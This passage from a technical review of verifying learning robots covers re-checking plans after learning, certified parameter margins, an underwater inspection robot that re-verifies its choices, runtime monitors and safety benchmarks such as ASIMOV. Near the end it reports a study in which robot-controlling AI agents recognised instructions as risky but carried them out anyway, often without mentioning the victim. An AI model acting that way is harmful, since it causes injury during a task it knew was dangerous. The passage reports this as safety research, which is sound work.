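Finally, suppose L's hatch jams and R learns to wait, so that the third row leads back to Dock. This adds no new combination of actions, so the safety property holds. But R now delivers forever and L never receives anything, which breaks the liveness property.

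### Which changes are safe

Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ be the set of all endless action sequences that a plan $S$ permits. The plan has a property if every sequence in this set satisfies it. Deleting a transition, or narrowing the condition under which the robot makes it, can only remove sequences, so the new plan $S'$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S).$$

If every original sequence had the property, every remaining sequence has it too. This holds for any property of this kind and for a plan of any size. Adding a transition or widening its condition can introduce new sequences that may not have the property.

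Some changes remove a condition from one transition and attach it to another. If the other transition already exists and leaves the same state, or if it leads straight back to that state, the robots cannot reach any new state or action. A safety property still holds, because it depends only on which states and actions the robots can reach. A liveness property also depends on the order of events, so it can fail if the change creates an endless loop between a delivery and its receipt, as the jammed hatch did. Gordon's results for a single plan, or one that all the robots share, are as follows.

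| Change to the plan | Safety property | Liveness property |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition from the same state, or back to that state | Always preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If each robot keeps its own plan, only deletion and narrowing remain safe. In Gordon's example, the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state when it would previously have switched to receiving. The rover's plan hasn't changed, so it gets ready to deliver as usual, which leaves the robots one step away from the forbidden combination.

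These results are limited because a robot that may only delete and narrow can stop doing things but can never learn to do anything new. Deletion can also leave the robots stuck. If the robots in the made-up example deleted the last row, they could reach Unload and find no permitted action there, with the samples still on board R. The liveness property would still count as preserved under the theorem, because a run that gets stuck is not an endless sequence. Gordon avoids such dead ends by assuming that the learner always leaves a plan with a next state for whatever the robots do. She adds that the learner must check that the new plan isn't useless, but does not say how.

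### Checking only what changed

After any other change the robot must check its plan again, though not necessarily all of it. In *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Spears describes a plan that tells a robot to move from location 3 to location 4. If learning changes only the destination, from 4 to 6, the robot can use incremental re-verification, which re-checks just the changed part and whatever depends on it.

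Gordon's general method starts the search at the state where the changed transition begins, if the robots can reach it. The search follows that transition first and continues from there. If the change only widens a condition, a safety property can be checked without a search, by testing whether any newly permitted action is forbidden. In the made-up plan, that would mean checking only "R delivers, L transmits".

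A similar quick test for liveness properties rejects a change if the new action could trigger a new obligation or replace a response the robots still have to make. The test never approves a change that breaks the property, but it rejects some harmless ones. For example, it would reject the widened third row because the row now contains another way to deliver, even though L would still receive the samples afterwards.

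### The half-billion-fold speed-up

Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans rather than on the rovers' own. The table gives her averages over 30 runs for three robots with 45 states each and 12 joint actions.

| Change and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General change, safety | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | 230 times |
| General change, liveness | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |
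| Widened condition, safety | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | 100,000 times |
| Widened condition, liveness | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | 480 million times |

The last row is the source of the half-billion-fold speed-up that Gordon reports and that Spears repeats in the MIRI interview. That figure depends on an unusually slow baseline. The full check was slow because it lists every violation and runs extra searches as it finds them, and these plans contained 12,553 violations on average after the change. The quick test only approves or rejects. When the changes caused no violations, a full check of a liveness property took only 0.77 seconds, and the quick test would still be about 130,000 times faster than that.

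The quick test also trades accuracy for speed, since half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. Gordon replies that a robot could try a long series of alternative changes in the time one full check takes. That seems fair, at least if the robot has plenty of helpful alternatives.

### What a verified plan leaves out

Gordon's method needs the plan to be an explicit, finite graph. Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding network has no list of states and no transitions to delete, and retraining can alter parameters throughout the network. The method also can't handle probabilities, which later researchers included when they verified an underwater robot's decisions. Nor can it handle deadlines, because a liveness property requires only that something happens eventually, even if that takes ten years.

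The plan must also be able to express the hazard. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how anyone could formalise harm, and Gordon wrote partly in answer to them. She agrees that Asimov's law is too general to implement directly and suggests replacing it with specific rules, such as never deleting a user's file. But her lander's plan contains no people, rocks or slopes, so rules about them cannot be written in its terms. To prove that a robot always stays a certain distance from people, a designer would first have to add people and distances to the plan.

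A proof can also be correct while the robot's beliefs are false. Gordon assumes that the robots see each other's actions or report them by radio. If a fault makes R believe that L is pausing when L is transmitting, R will deliver at the wrong moment while following its verified plan exactly. The hospital robot had the same problem with its estimate for corridor A. Model checking can show that a robot will follow a rule given what it believes, but someone has to check the beliefs separately.

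Spears later moved towards checking robots while they run. In the MIRI interview, she says she has always found formal methods computationally hard to scale to complex real-world problems. She recommends the direction taken by NASA researchers who worked on adaptive flight control and by John Rushby of SRI International, who proposed a safety case built around a runtime monitor. She prefers a design with a simple physics-based controller at the lower level and a monitor above it that enforces strict guarantees where they are needed.

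A monitor can catch some faults that a proof about the plan would miss, such as one rover coming too close to another. But Gordon's original paper contains a good argument against relying on a monitor alone. Blocking a forbidden action at the last moment doesn't ensure that the rest of the plan is any good. For example, a delivery robot whose monitor keeps stopping it in front of people may be harmless, but it could also block a hospital corridor.

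### Re-checking neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks prove statements such as "no change to these few pixels will alter how the network classifies this image". Some recent verifiers reuse parts of earlier proofs, but the gains are modest. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records which combinations of neuron states it has ruled out and skips them when it checks related statements. This made it up to 1.9 times faster.

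Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a different form of reuse in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. Their verifier stores a range of neuron values, partway through the network, from which it has already proved the right outcome. If the values for a later question fall within that range, the verifier can stop there. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing one. They also found cases in which reuse is very unlikely to save any time, even though the networks in that part of the study had only seven layers of 200 neurons.

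Both projects mainly reuse proofs across several questions about one unchanged network, which is easier than re-verifying a network after it learns. Das and colleagues note that earlier researchers had carried proofs over to quantised networks, whose parameters are rounded to save memory. Rounding changes a network much less than retraining does. Gordon could re-check only a small part of a plan because changing one transition left most of the others unchanged. Retraining usually shifts many parameters at once, and each can affect the network's response to a wide range of inputs.

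Her other idea, changes that are safe in advance, has transferred better. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a network that meets a requirement and work out how far each parameter can move without violating it. If $\theta_i$ is the current value of a parameter and $\alpha_i$ its certified margin, the new value $\theta_i'$ must satisfy

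$$\theta_i - \alpha_i \le \theta_i' \le \theta_i + \alpha_i.$$

Any learning method may then produce an update, and the system clips every parameter that exceeds its margin. The logic resembles Gordon's proof for deletion. Every network within the margins meets the requirement, so it doesn't matter which one results from learning.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find the margins by calculating how far the network's outputs could move if all its parameters varied within their ranges. These estimates become more pessimistic with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network may get almost no room to change. They tested the method on image and text classifiers, and in the test with photographs they retrained only the final layer after the first task. They required a minimum average accuracy on earlier tasks, which a robot could meet while still failing to recognise a child on the floor.

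*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to policies that choose actions, which is closer to what a robot needs. An engineer supplies a rule that identifies the unsafe actions in each state. The policy assigns a probability to every action, and the robot takes the most probable one. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their combined probability must stay above $M/(1+M)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. At least one of them must then have a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the robot always picks a safe action.

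They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole. The agent learned one map, then retrained on a second with holes in different places. The table shows how safely it behaved on the first map after retraining, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method of retraining | Risky squares where it chose safely | Safe attempts at the first map |
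|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

As the first row shows, an agent can have a high average and still fall into a hole, because a single bad choice on its usual route is enough to send it there. All three methods learned the second map perfectly, but on a larger 8-by-8 grid, SafeAdapt's restriction reduced the agent's performance on the new map.

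Anisimov and colleagues see an advantage over runtime filters, which can hide the fact that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely. So far, the method requires a finite list of states, as Gordon's did, which a real robot's camera images don't provide. The certificate also covers only the first map, so the agent can still fall into the second map's holes while it is learning to avoid them. Robots often need to learn because their surroundings have changed, and an engineer would have to identify the new hazards before the robot started practising among them.

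## An underwater robot that verifies its decisions as it works

Gordon's method can prove that a plan never breaks a rule, but it can't handle an action that usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses its own experience to estimate the chance of such failures and checks its plan again before each risky step. The robot is an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects an offshore wind farm, so far only in simulation.

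### The mission

Chains tether floating wind turbines to heavy anchors on the sea bed. The robot travels to each chain and records its condition. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a high-pressure water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or in very rare cases cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a failure, the robot can try again or skip the chain. Skipping is safer, but then someone has to send another robot or a human crew to finish the job.

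A plan consists of a yes or no for each remaining chain, so six chains allow 2⁶ = 64 plans. The robot considers only plans that meet two requirements. The chance of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed what is left in the battery. Among these plans, it picks one that cleans the most chains. This is an evaluative decision with two hard limits placed in front of the ranking. (A limit of 5% per mission may suit a robot alone at sea, but it would be far too high for one that could injure someone.)

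### A model with uncertain rates

The robot checks its plans against a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that lists the possible states of the mission, such as "cleaning chain 3", and gives a rate for each move from one state to another. Let $c$, $f$ and $d$ be the hourly rates at which cleaning ends in success, failure and damage. The chance that an attempt ends within $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-(c+f+d)t}$, and the chance that it ends in damage is $d/(c+f+d)$. If the robot keeps trying until it either succeeds or breaks something, the overall chance of damage is

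$$\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

A probabilistic model checker does this kind of calculation for the whole mission. It normally requires a single value for each rate, but the exact rates are unknown, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the calculation can amplify errors in the estimates. They therefore give the checker a range for each uncertain rate, and it returns one range for the chance of damage and another for energy use. The robot can then reject a plan if the worse end of either range breaks a requirement.

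Engineers list the states and moves before the mission. They also fix the rates for inspection, travel and preparation, using data from earlier trials. The robot learns only the rates for success, failure and damage.

### Learning from failed attempts

Cleaning fails often enough for the robot to count the failures. Suppose experts initially put the failure rate at $\lambda_0$ per hour and trust that figure as much as they would trust $t_0$ hours of observation. After $n$ failures in $t$ hours of cleaning, the new estimate is

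$$\lambda = \frac{t_0 \lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}.$$

This is the standard Bayesian result for a rate with a Gamma prior, a common way to express initial beliefs about rates. Zhao and colleagues let the experts give ranges for $\lambda_0$ and $t_0$, and prove which combinations produce the lowest and highest estimates.

A made-up example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose the experts put the failure rate between 1 and 2 per hour and give that estimate as much weight as 1 to 2 hours of observation. For simplicity, assume the success rate is 2 per hour and ignore damage. The robot then needs $1 + f/2$ attempts on average to clean a chain, and each attempt uses 5 units of energy. The robot has 21 units to spare. Two failures in half an hour raise the lowest estimate of the failure rate from 1 to (2 × 1 + 2) / (2 + 0.5) = 1.6 per hour, and the highest from 2 to (1 × 2 + 2) / (1 + 0.5)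 = 2.67.

| | Before the first attempt | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per hour | 1 to 2 | 1.6 to 2.67 |
| Expected further attempts | 1.5 to 2 | 1.8 to 2.33 |
| Expected further energy | 7.5 to 10 | 9 to 11.7 |
| Energy to spare | 21 | 11 |
| Decision | Clean | Skip |

With the old range, the robot would have tried a third time, because 10 units is less than 11. The new range reaches 11.7 units, so the robot skips the chain. A robot that used only the middle values (1.5 failures per hour, weighted as 1.5 hours of observation) would now estimate 2.125 failures per hour and 10.3 units of energy, so it would try a third time.

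### Learning from damage that has not happened

Catastrophic damage should never happen to the robot, so there are no events from which to estimate its rate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, but experts can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for such an event. Zhao and colleagues ask them only how likely the rate is to lie in each of a few ranges. In the simulated mission, the prior assigned a probability of about 88% to damage rates up to 10⁻⁸, 10% to rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2% to anything higher.

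Infinitely many distributions fit those three figures, and each leads to a different estimate after a time $t$ without damage. The upper limit of these estimates is

$$\lambda_u = \max \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, \theta_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, \theta_i},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability that the experts gave to range $i$, and $\lambda_i$ may lie anywhere in that range. A similar formula gives the lower limit. The robot treats success at cleaning a chain as a one-off event too, and estimates its rate in the same way. The longer it works on a chain without success, the lower $c$ might be, and the higher the possible chance of damage $d/(c+d)$.

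With the mission's figures, $\lambda_u$ is about $0.0075/t$ early on. The rule of three would give $3/t$ for the same clean record, 400 times as high. The two aren't strictly comparable, because $\lambda_u$ limits an average and the rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound. The robot's figure is so low mainly because the experts were 98% sure from the start that damage was extremely rare. If they had given 20% instead of 2% to the highest range, the same record would give about $0.085/t$, eleven times as much. An assessor who accepts the robot's figure for damage is therefore mostly accepting the experts' opinion.

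### The simulated mission

Zhao and colleagues ran the mission with six chains arranged in a hexagon. When the robot reached chain 3, all eight plans that included cleaning that chain met both requirements, so the robot chose to clean every remaining chain. Its first attempt to clean chain 3 failed. When it checked again, that plan no longer qualified, so the robot picked at random from three plans that tied for second best. The second attempt also failed, which left five acceptable plans. The robot chose the one that would clean the most chains, and its third attempt worked. By the time it reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

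The run shows that the method works from start to finish. How much the learning contributed is unclear, because each failure also used up energy and Zhao and colleagues did not compare the robot with one that uses single estimates.

Zhao and colleagues tested the estimator for regular events separately, using a true rate of 3 that was not given to the estimator. If the experts' range included 3, the estimates converged on it. If the range excluded 3 and the experts had trusted it heavily, the estimator needed far more observations to correct the error. The formula assumes a constant rate, so they suggest adding a method that detects when the rate changes.

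The model checker used almost all the computing time. The paper calls the delay reasonable for this mission, but the number of plans doubles with each additional chain, so a mission with twenty chains would start with over a million plans.

### RoboSAPIENS adds a checking step

The European research project RoboSAPIENS, which Aarhus University coordinates, is developing a general version of this idea. It began in January 2024 and runs for 36 months. It builds on MAPE-K, a common design for software that adapts itself. The software monitors the robot, analyses anything unusual, plans a change and executes it, and all four steps share a store of knowledge (the K). *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, making the design MAPLE-K.

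Suppose a robot is taking a laptop apart and a screw won't turn. The software works out the likely cause and plans to use more force or a different tool. The Legitimate step then tests the plan on a digital twin, a simulation that receives data from the real robot. If the plan fails, the planner has to come up with another.

The underwater robot chooses from a fixed list of plans, whereas a MAPLE-K planner may use deep learning to propose changes that no engineer listed. The Legitimate step has to be more conservative. *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software* (Baxter, van Acker and colleagues, 2025) rules out a neural network for this step because the network could not always ensure compliance with safety requirements. The paper also does not allow the step itself to adapt.

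A second safeguard, the trustworthiness checker, sits next to the robot's controller and screens the changes that the loop sends. The checker is there because a plan can pass the Legitimate step on a false assumption. For example, a ship may need to zigzag to collect data about its own motion, but the checker should allow this only if there is enough clear water around it. Larsen and colleagues still put "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data can mislead the whole system.

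They want to spare developers from recertifying a robot every time it adapts to something unforeseen. An assessor would have to approve the checking process once and then accept its results, which requires a lot of trust in a process that will often rely on simulation.

The project has four industrial uses.

| Use | What the robot or ship changes | What the Legitimate step checks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking laptops apart for refurbishment | Its tool or the force it applies | Safety and performance in simulation |
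| A fleet of mobile robots on a factory floor | Routes and the division of work | The new schedule in simulation |
| Predicting a ship's motion | The model of how the ship moves | Whether predictions improve |
| A production line shared by people and robots | The robots' movements and activities | Health risks under worst-case conditions |

The *Gunnerus*, a Norwegian research ship, is the closest example to a robot that learns how to decide. It became five metres longer in 2018, so the old model of its motion no longer fits. The software is meant to correct the model with data collected at sea. The planned check is for accuracy, but a model that predicts better on average could still predict worse in a critical manoeuvre.

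### Results by late 2026

Published results cover parts of the loop, mostly in simulation or the laboratory. Baxter and colleagues tested a full loop on a TurtleBot 4, a small research robot, after partly blocking its laser scanner. The robot estimated which directions were blocked and planned turns to scan them. In many cases it could still find its way, but more slowly. The physical tests revealed two problems the simulations had missed. Noise in the scanner's data made the robot spin unnecessarily, and the scanner's software didn't follow its specification, so the robot had trouble telling a blocked view from an empty one. Both problems were fixable, but a Legitimate step that relied on the same simulations would have missed them too.

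In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024), Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues had an older TurtleBot send each movement command to a digital twin for approval. Among other things, the twin checked that the robot could brake before reaching the nearest obstacle ahead. The system reduced the gap between the robot's expected and actual speeds by up to 41%, a measure of control rather than of collisions avoided.

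*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for the monitoring and analysis steps that looks for conditions unlike those in its training data. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, it scored up to 98% for a simulated ferry and 96% for a mobile robot. For the mobile robot, though, it confidently labelled 48.75% of cases as familiar and the other 51.25% as unfamiliar, with no uncertain cases, which the researchers see as a possible sign of overconfidence. They also chose the disturbances (wind, waves and currents for the ferry, sensor noise for the robot), so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would detect conditions nobody anticipated.

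For the laptop robot, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a formal model with a variant of the MAPE-K loop, and an assurance case built from that model. For the shared production line, Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* reports first findings on a robot that works fast when nobody is near and, when someone approaches, slows to a speed acceptable for the body part it might hit. This is useful, but as described it doesn't have to involve learning.

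According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project aims for technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory. RoboSAPIENS scheduled tests of its platform on the four uses to continue until December 2026. Fraunhofer IFF says more testing in real factories is still to come.

### When an adaptation counts as safe

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, define a safe adaptation in general terms, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Larsen and colleagues do. Under their definition, an adaptation is safe if applying any of its possible configurations would not bring the system into a hazardous state or contribute to one, and if none of its switching actions would cause or contribute to a hazard. For instance, a robot arm might be safe with both its old and new settings but drop its load while switching between them.

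Diemert and Weber then sort adaptations into four classes by the safety argument each one needs. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller, where the hazard is water staying above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

| Class | Condition | Water heater | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The change cannot affect safety functions | A separate monitor shuts the valve and cuts the power | Fixed |
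| Type I | Designers defined every option and showed it to be safe in all permitted conditions | Ten controller settings, all safe | Fixed |
| Type II | Designers defined every option, but each is safe only under certain conditions | An aggressive setting for cold, fast-flowing water | The system adds the conditions and evidence that they hold |
| Type III | Designers could not define the options in advance | A neural network that changes in use | The system adds its own test results and monitoring data |

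In the Type III example, the heater tests each new network in simulation before using it. It also tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if that time exceeds, say, a minute in an hour. Diemert and Weber accept that such tests leave some uncertainty about whether the new network is safe.

Whether a decision is Type I or Type II depends on when its options are safe, not on whether the robot learns. If the hospital robot's developer had shown that both corridors were safe at all hours, the choice between them would be Type I, and nothing the robot learned about them could make its choice hazardous. If corridor A is safe only at night, the choice is Type II. The safety case must then record that condition, and the robot needs evidence that it is night before it takes corridor A.

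The underwater robot fits the scheme less neatly, because its designers defined all 64 plans, as in Type II, but the robot works out during the mission whether each plan is safe enough, as in Type III. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they may have missed some classes, and they had tried the scheme only on the water heater. They add that for a real heater they would probably just install the separate monitor.

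### The assumptions people fixed beforehand

The underwater robot's estimates change with every attempt, but its list of states, the experts' ranges and the 5% limit stay the same. Because the robot checks its decisions during operation, an assessor could review these fixed parts once and would not need to approve each new estimate, which is an advantage over a retrained neural network.

However, every result depends on those fixed parts being right. If the water jet can weaken a chain so that it breaks a month later, but the model has no state for a weakened chain, the robot will never learn how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the robot always knows which state it is in, and they list the expertise needed to build the model as one of the method's limitations.

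Using ranges does not protect the hospital robot against a missing distinction. Suppose its developer had put the chance of a near-collision in corridor A between 5% and 15%, and given this estimate as much weight as 5 to 15 observed crossings. Corridor A would initially cost between 90 and 150, against 96 for corridor B, and a cautious robot would take B. After forty quiet nights, the same formula (with crossings in place of hours) gives a chance between 0.6% and 4.1%, and a cost between 63 and 85, so corridor A now costs less than B across the whole range. The learned range excludes the true daytime chance of 15%, which was within the original range.

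A runtime checker could catch this mistake only if someone had written down the assumption that night and day are alike. Some of the RoboSAPIENS researchers are therefore working on ways to find such gaps earlier. *UAMTERS* (2026) uses mutation analysis, which means planting faults on purpose, to judge whether the test suites for the Legitimate step are good enough. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets engineers question a language model about what could be uncertain in their robot's design. Sixteen practitioners from the four industrial uses tried it and rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average, but the study did not measure how many important uncertainties the tool missed.

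## Testing a robot's judgement with verified rules and safety scenarios

Gordon's rovers and the underwater robot check a plan before they carry it out. An assessor may also want to examine the judgement a robot uses to choose between plans. If a designer has written the robot's reasons as explicit rules, software can prove what the robot will choose in every case the rules distinguish. If a neural network makes the choice, the assessor has to put the robot in many situations and see what it does. For ethical questions, Fisher and colleagues likewise recommend verifying the rules where they are explicit and otherwise testing the system in scenarios that call for ethical behaviour.

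### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide the control of an autonomous system into three layers, which they illustrate with aircraft. The reactions layer is fast feedback, like an autopilot keeping the plane level. The rules layer holds explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer holds general priorities for situations the rules do not cover, like a pilot's airmanship.

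Principles need their own layer, as the example of a drone about to crash shows. The drone's rules forbid it to cross a geofence (a virtual boundary) around an unpopulated area. But if its only alternative is to come down among people, it should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary. A designer could express such priorities as penalties. Fisher and colleagues suggest that hitting a pile of rubbish should carry a smaller penalty than hitting the car parked next to it, and that harming a person should carry a larger penalty than any outcome that hurts nobody.

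Rules suit model checking because they deal with distinct cases. Reactions involve continuous movement, so checking them requires either a rough approximation or much more demanding mathematics. Researchers have also verified some ethical choices in the principles layer, but people still had to supply the priorities.

Fisher and colleagues propose deciding what to verify by looking at how authorities license people for the same job. A pilot's exam is a good start, but it leaves out what any human already knows, such as that a plane needs both its wings. Written questions also work badly for software, which can memorise answers without being able to apply them. The requirements should include a minimum amount of useful work, since an air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft.

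### An agent with reasons an assessor can read

For the upper two layers, Fisher and colleagues favour a belief-desire-intention agent. This program stores, in a form an assessor can read, the information it treats as true (its beliefs), its goals (its desires) and the plans it has committed to (its intentions).

Suppose the hospital robot ran on such an agent, with the goal of delivering medicines and three yes-or-no beliefs: whether corridor B is open, whether corridor A is busy and whether the delivery is urgent. It has three plans:

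- If B is open, take B.
- If B is closed and A is not busy, take A.
- If B is closed and A is busy, wait and call the ward.

The assessor wants proof that the robot never chooses corridor A while it believes that A is busy:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{Bel}(\text{A is busy}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{choose}(\text{A})\big).$$

Three beliefs allow eight combinations. The robot takes A in only two of them, and in both it believes that A is not busy, so the property holds. If the developer then added a top-priority plan to take A whenever the delivery is urgent, because A is 30 seconds faster, a model checker would return a counterexample in which the delivery is urgent and A is busy. The same principle applies to real agents, which have far more combinations. Some tools check the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model, which is slower but removes the risk that the two differ.

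*Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a possible way to certify drones. Makers could show that their drones follow the air rules that human pilots should follow.

A proof of this kind remains valid after some kinds of learning. It covers every combination of beliefs, so nobody has to repeat it when the robot revises its beliefs. If learning changes the plans, someone has to check them again, as with Gordon's rovers.

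Like Gordon's proofs, however, this one takes the robot's beliefs as given. After forty quiet nights, a learned component might wrongly report at noon that corridor A is not busy. If corridor B were closed, the robot would then drive into a crowd of visitors without violating the proven property. The hard part of the decision is now classifying a corridor as busy or not from camera images and past experience. The learned component does this, and the proof doesn't cover it.

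### A robot that monitors its own certificate

Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a robot should check during operation whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. The robot responds if it has left those limits or is about to, but it does not issue itself a new certificate. This differs from the usual meaning of "self-certification", in which a manufacturer declares its own product compliant.

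The agent at the centre of the design consults four models. A safety model, which engineers derive from the safety case, describes the certified limits and the assumptions behind them. A self model describes the robot's parts and how they should behave. A task model lists the robot's jobs, and an interaction model sets out what it must tell people. Runtime monitors compare events with the safety model and warn the agent of violations.

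The paper's example is a drone that must report its flight status at least once a second:

$$\Box\,\Diamond_{\le 1}\ \text{send}(\text{flight status}, \text{user}).$$

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the drone detects damage, the agent adopts the belief that the antenna isn't working, and a monitor concludes that the drone can no longer send. That doesn't follow, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as broken. The agent next considers whether the drone can still send. If it can, it meets the requirement and may continue. Otherwise the agent looks for another way to carry on safely or, at worst, makes an emergency landing.

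This works better for broken parts than for altered judgement. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and reports only 10 times, the agent can easily spot the fault. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to catch, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that has learned something false is like the miscalibrated sensor, since all its parts are working normally.

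The safety model could still help if it recorded the limits of the evidence. If the maker had seen the hospital robot use only corridor B by day, an engineer could add the line "by day, the robot uses corridor B". A monitor would then flag the first daytime trip through corridor A, before the robot came near anyone. But someone has to think of adding that line. Fisher, Collins and colleagues expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long and informal, and they left building such systems to future work.

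### Test questions from hospital records

Google DeepMind, which develops AI models for robots, tests their judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first in March, along with robot "constitutions", sets of written rules meant to make a model's choices safer. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a model's score was the share of cases in which its verdict, safe or unsafe, matched the human verdict.

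Six months later, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0. Many of its scenarios start from injury reports in a national database, supplied by emergency departments at about 100 US hospitals. An AI model turns a report into a short scenario and a possible action, and a second model can give feedback on the draft until it is good enough. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to tell her at once. The model under test has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, and judge whether the action would remove, reduce or increase the risk.

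Other items are videos in which the model must find the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. In a third set, the model receives a generated picture and a rule about its own body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". It must point to the objects it may handle, and pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation.

Human raters decide what counts as a right answer, and Jindal and colleagues discard items on which the raters disagree too much.

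| Part | Items | Agreement required | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written injury scenarios | 319 | Five raters, with low-consensus items removed | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; top models reached 74% on the effect of an action |
| Videos of 5 to 10 seconds | 287 | 60%, and similar times for the last chance to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro found the last chance to within 0.75 seconds on average |
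| Pictures with a rule about the robot | 164 | 80% that a forbidden object is present | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Removing disputed items makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes cases in which reasonable people disagree about what is safe, which a robot will also meet at work. The number of items also limits what a good score can prove. The scenarios aren't a random sample of the robot's work, but even if they were, a perfect score on all 319 would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 1%, by the rule of three.

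Models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026 DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. DeepMind calls this its safest robotics model, and IT Brief UK links that claim to the ASIMOV2 benchmark. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the scores that DeepMind published.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
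|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

According to Utomo, ER 1.6 had come out only in April, so a score can go badly out of date within four months. The change here was a large improvement, but an assessor could not have known that from the version number.

A score of 93% is still far below what a safety function needs. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop when someone comes near "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, so the model would not be allowed to run the hospital robot's deliveries if a mistake could injure someone.

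### From answering to acting

On the day it released ER 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests a planning model while it directs a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls (commands that would start an action), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that the model must monitor its surroundings. DeepMind's announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety report, so the figures in the table above come from other tests.

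Testing a model's actions as well as its answers matters because a model can recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) put twelve planning agents in 91 simulated household scenes where a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. Ten of the twelve agents judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when they controlled the robot. In about half of the attempts that ended in harm, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

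The same study tested eight vision-language-action models, the same kind of network as π*0.6. They almost never refused, and they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Fine-tuning them on the tasks increased the harm. A safety score may therefore not carry over from one version to the next, because a robot that learns its job better may become more dangerous even if its judgement hasn't got worse.

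Formal rules can also help to score test runs. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, write requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. Suppose the contact force $F_t$ must never exceed $F_{\max}$. The margin for a run is then

$$\rho = \min_t\,(F_{\max} - F_t).$$

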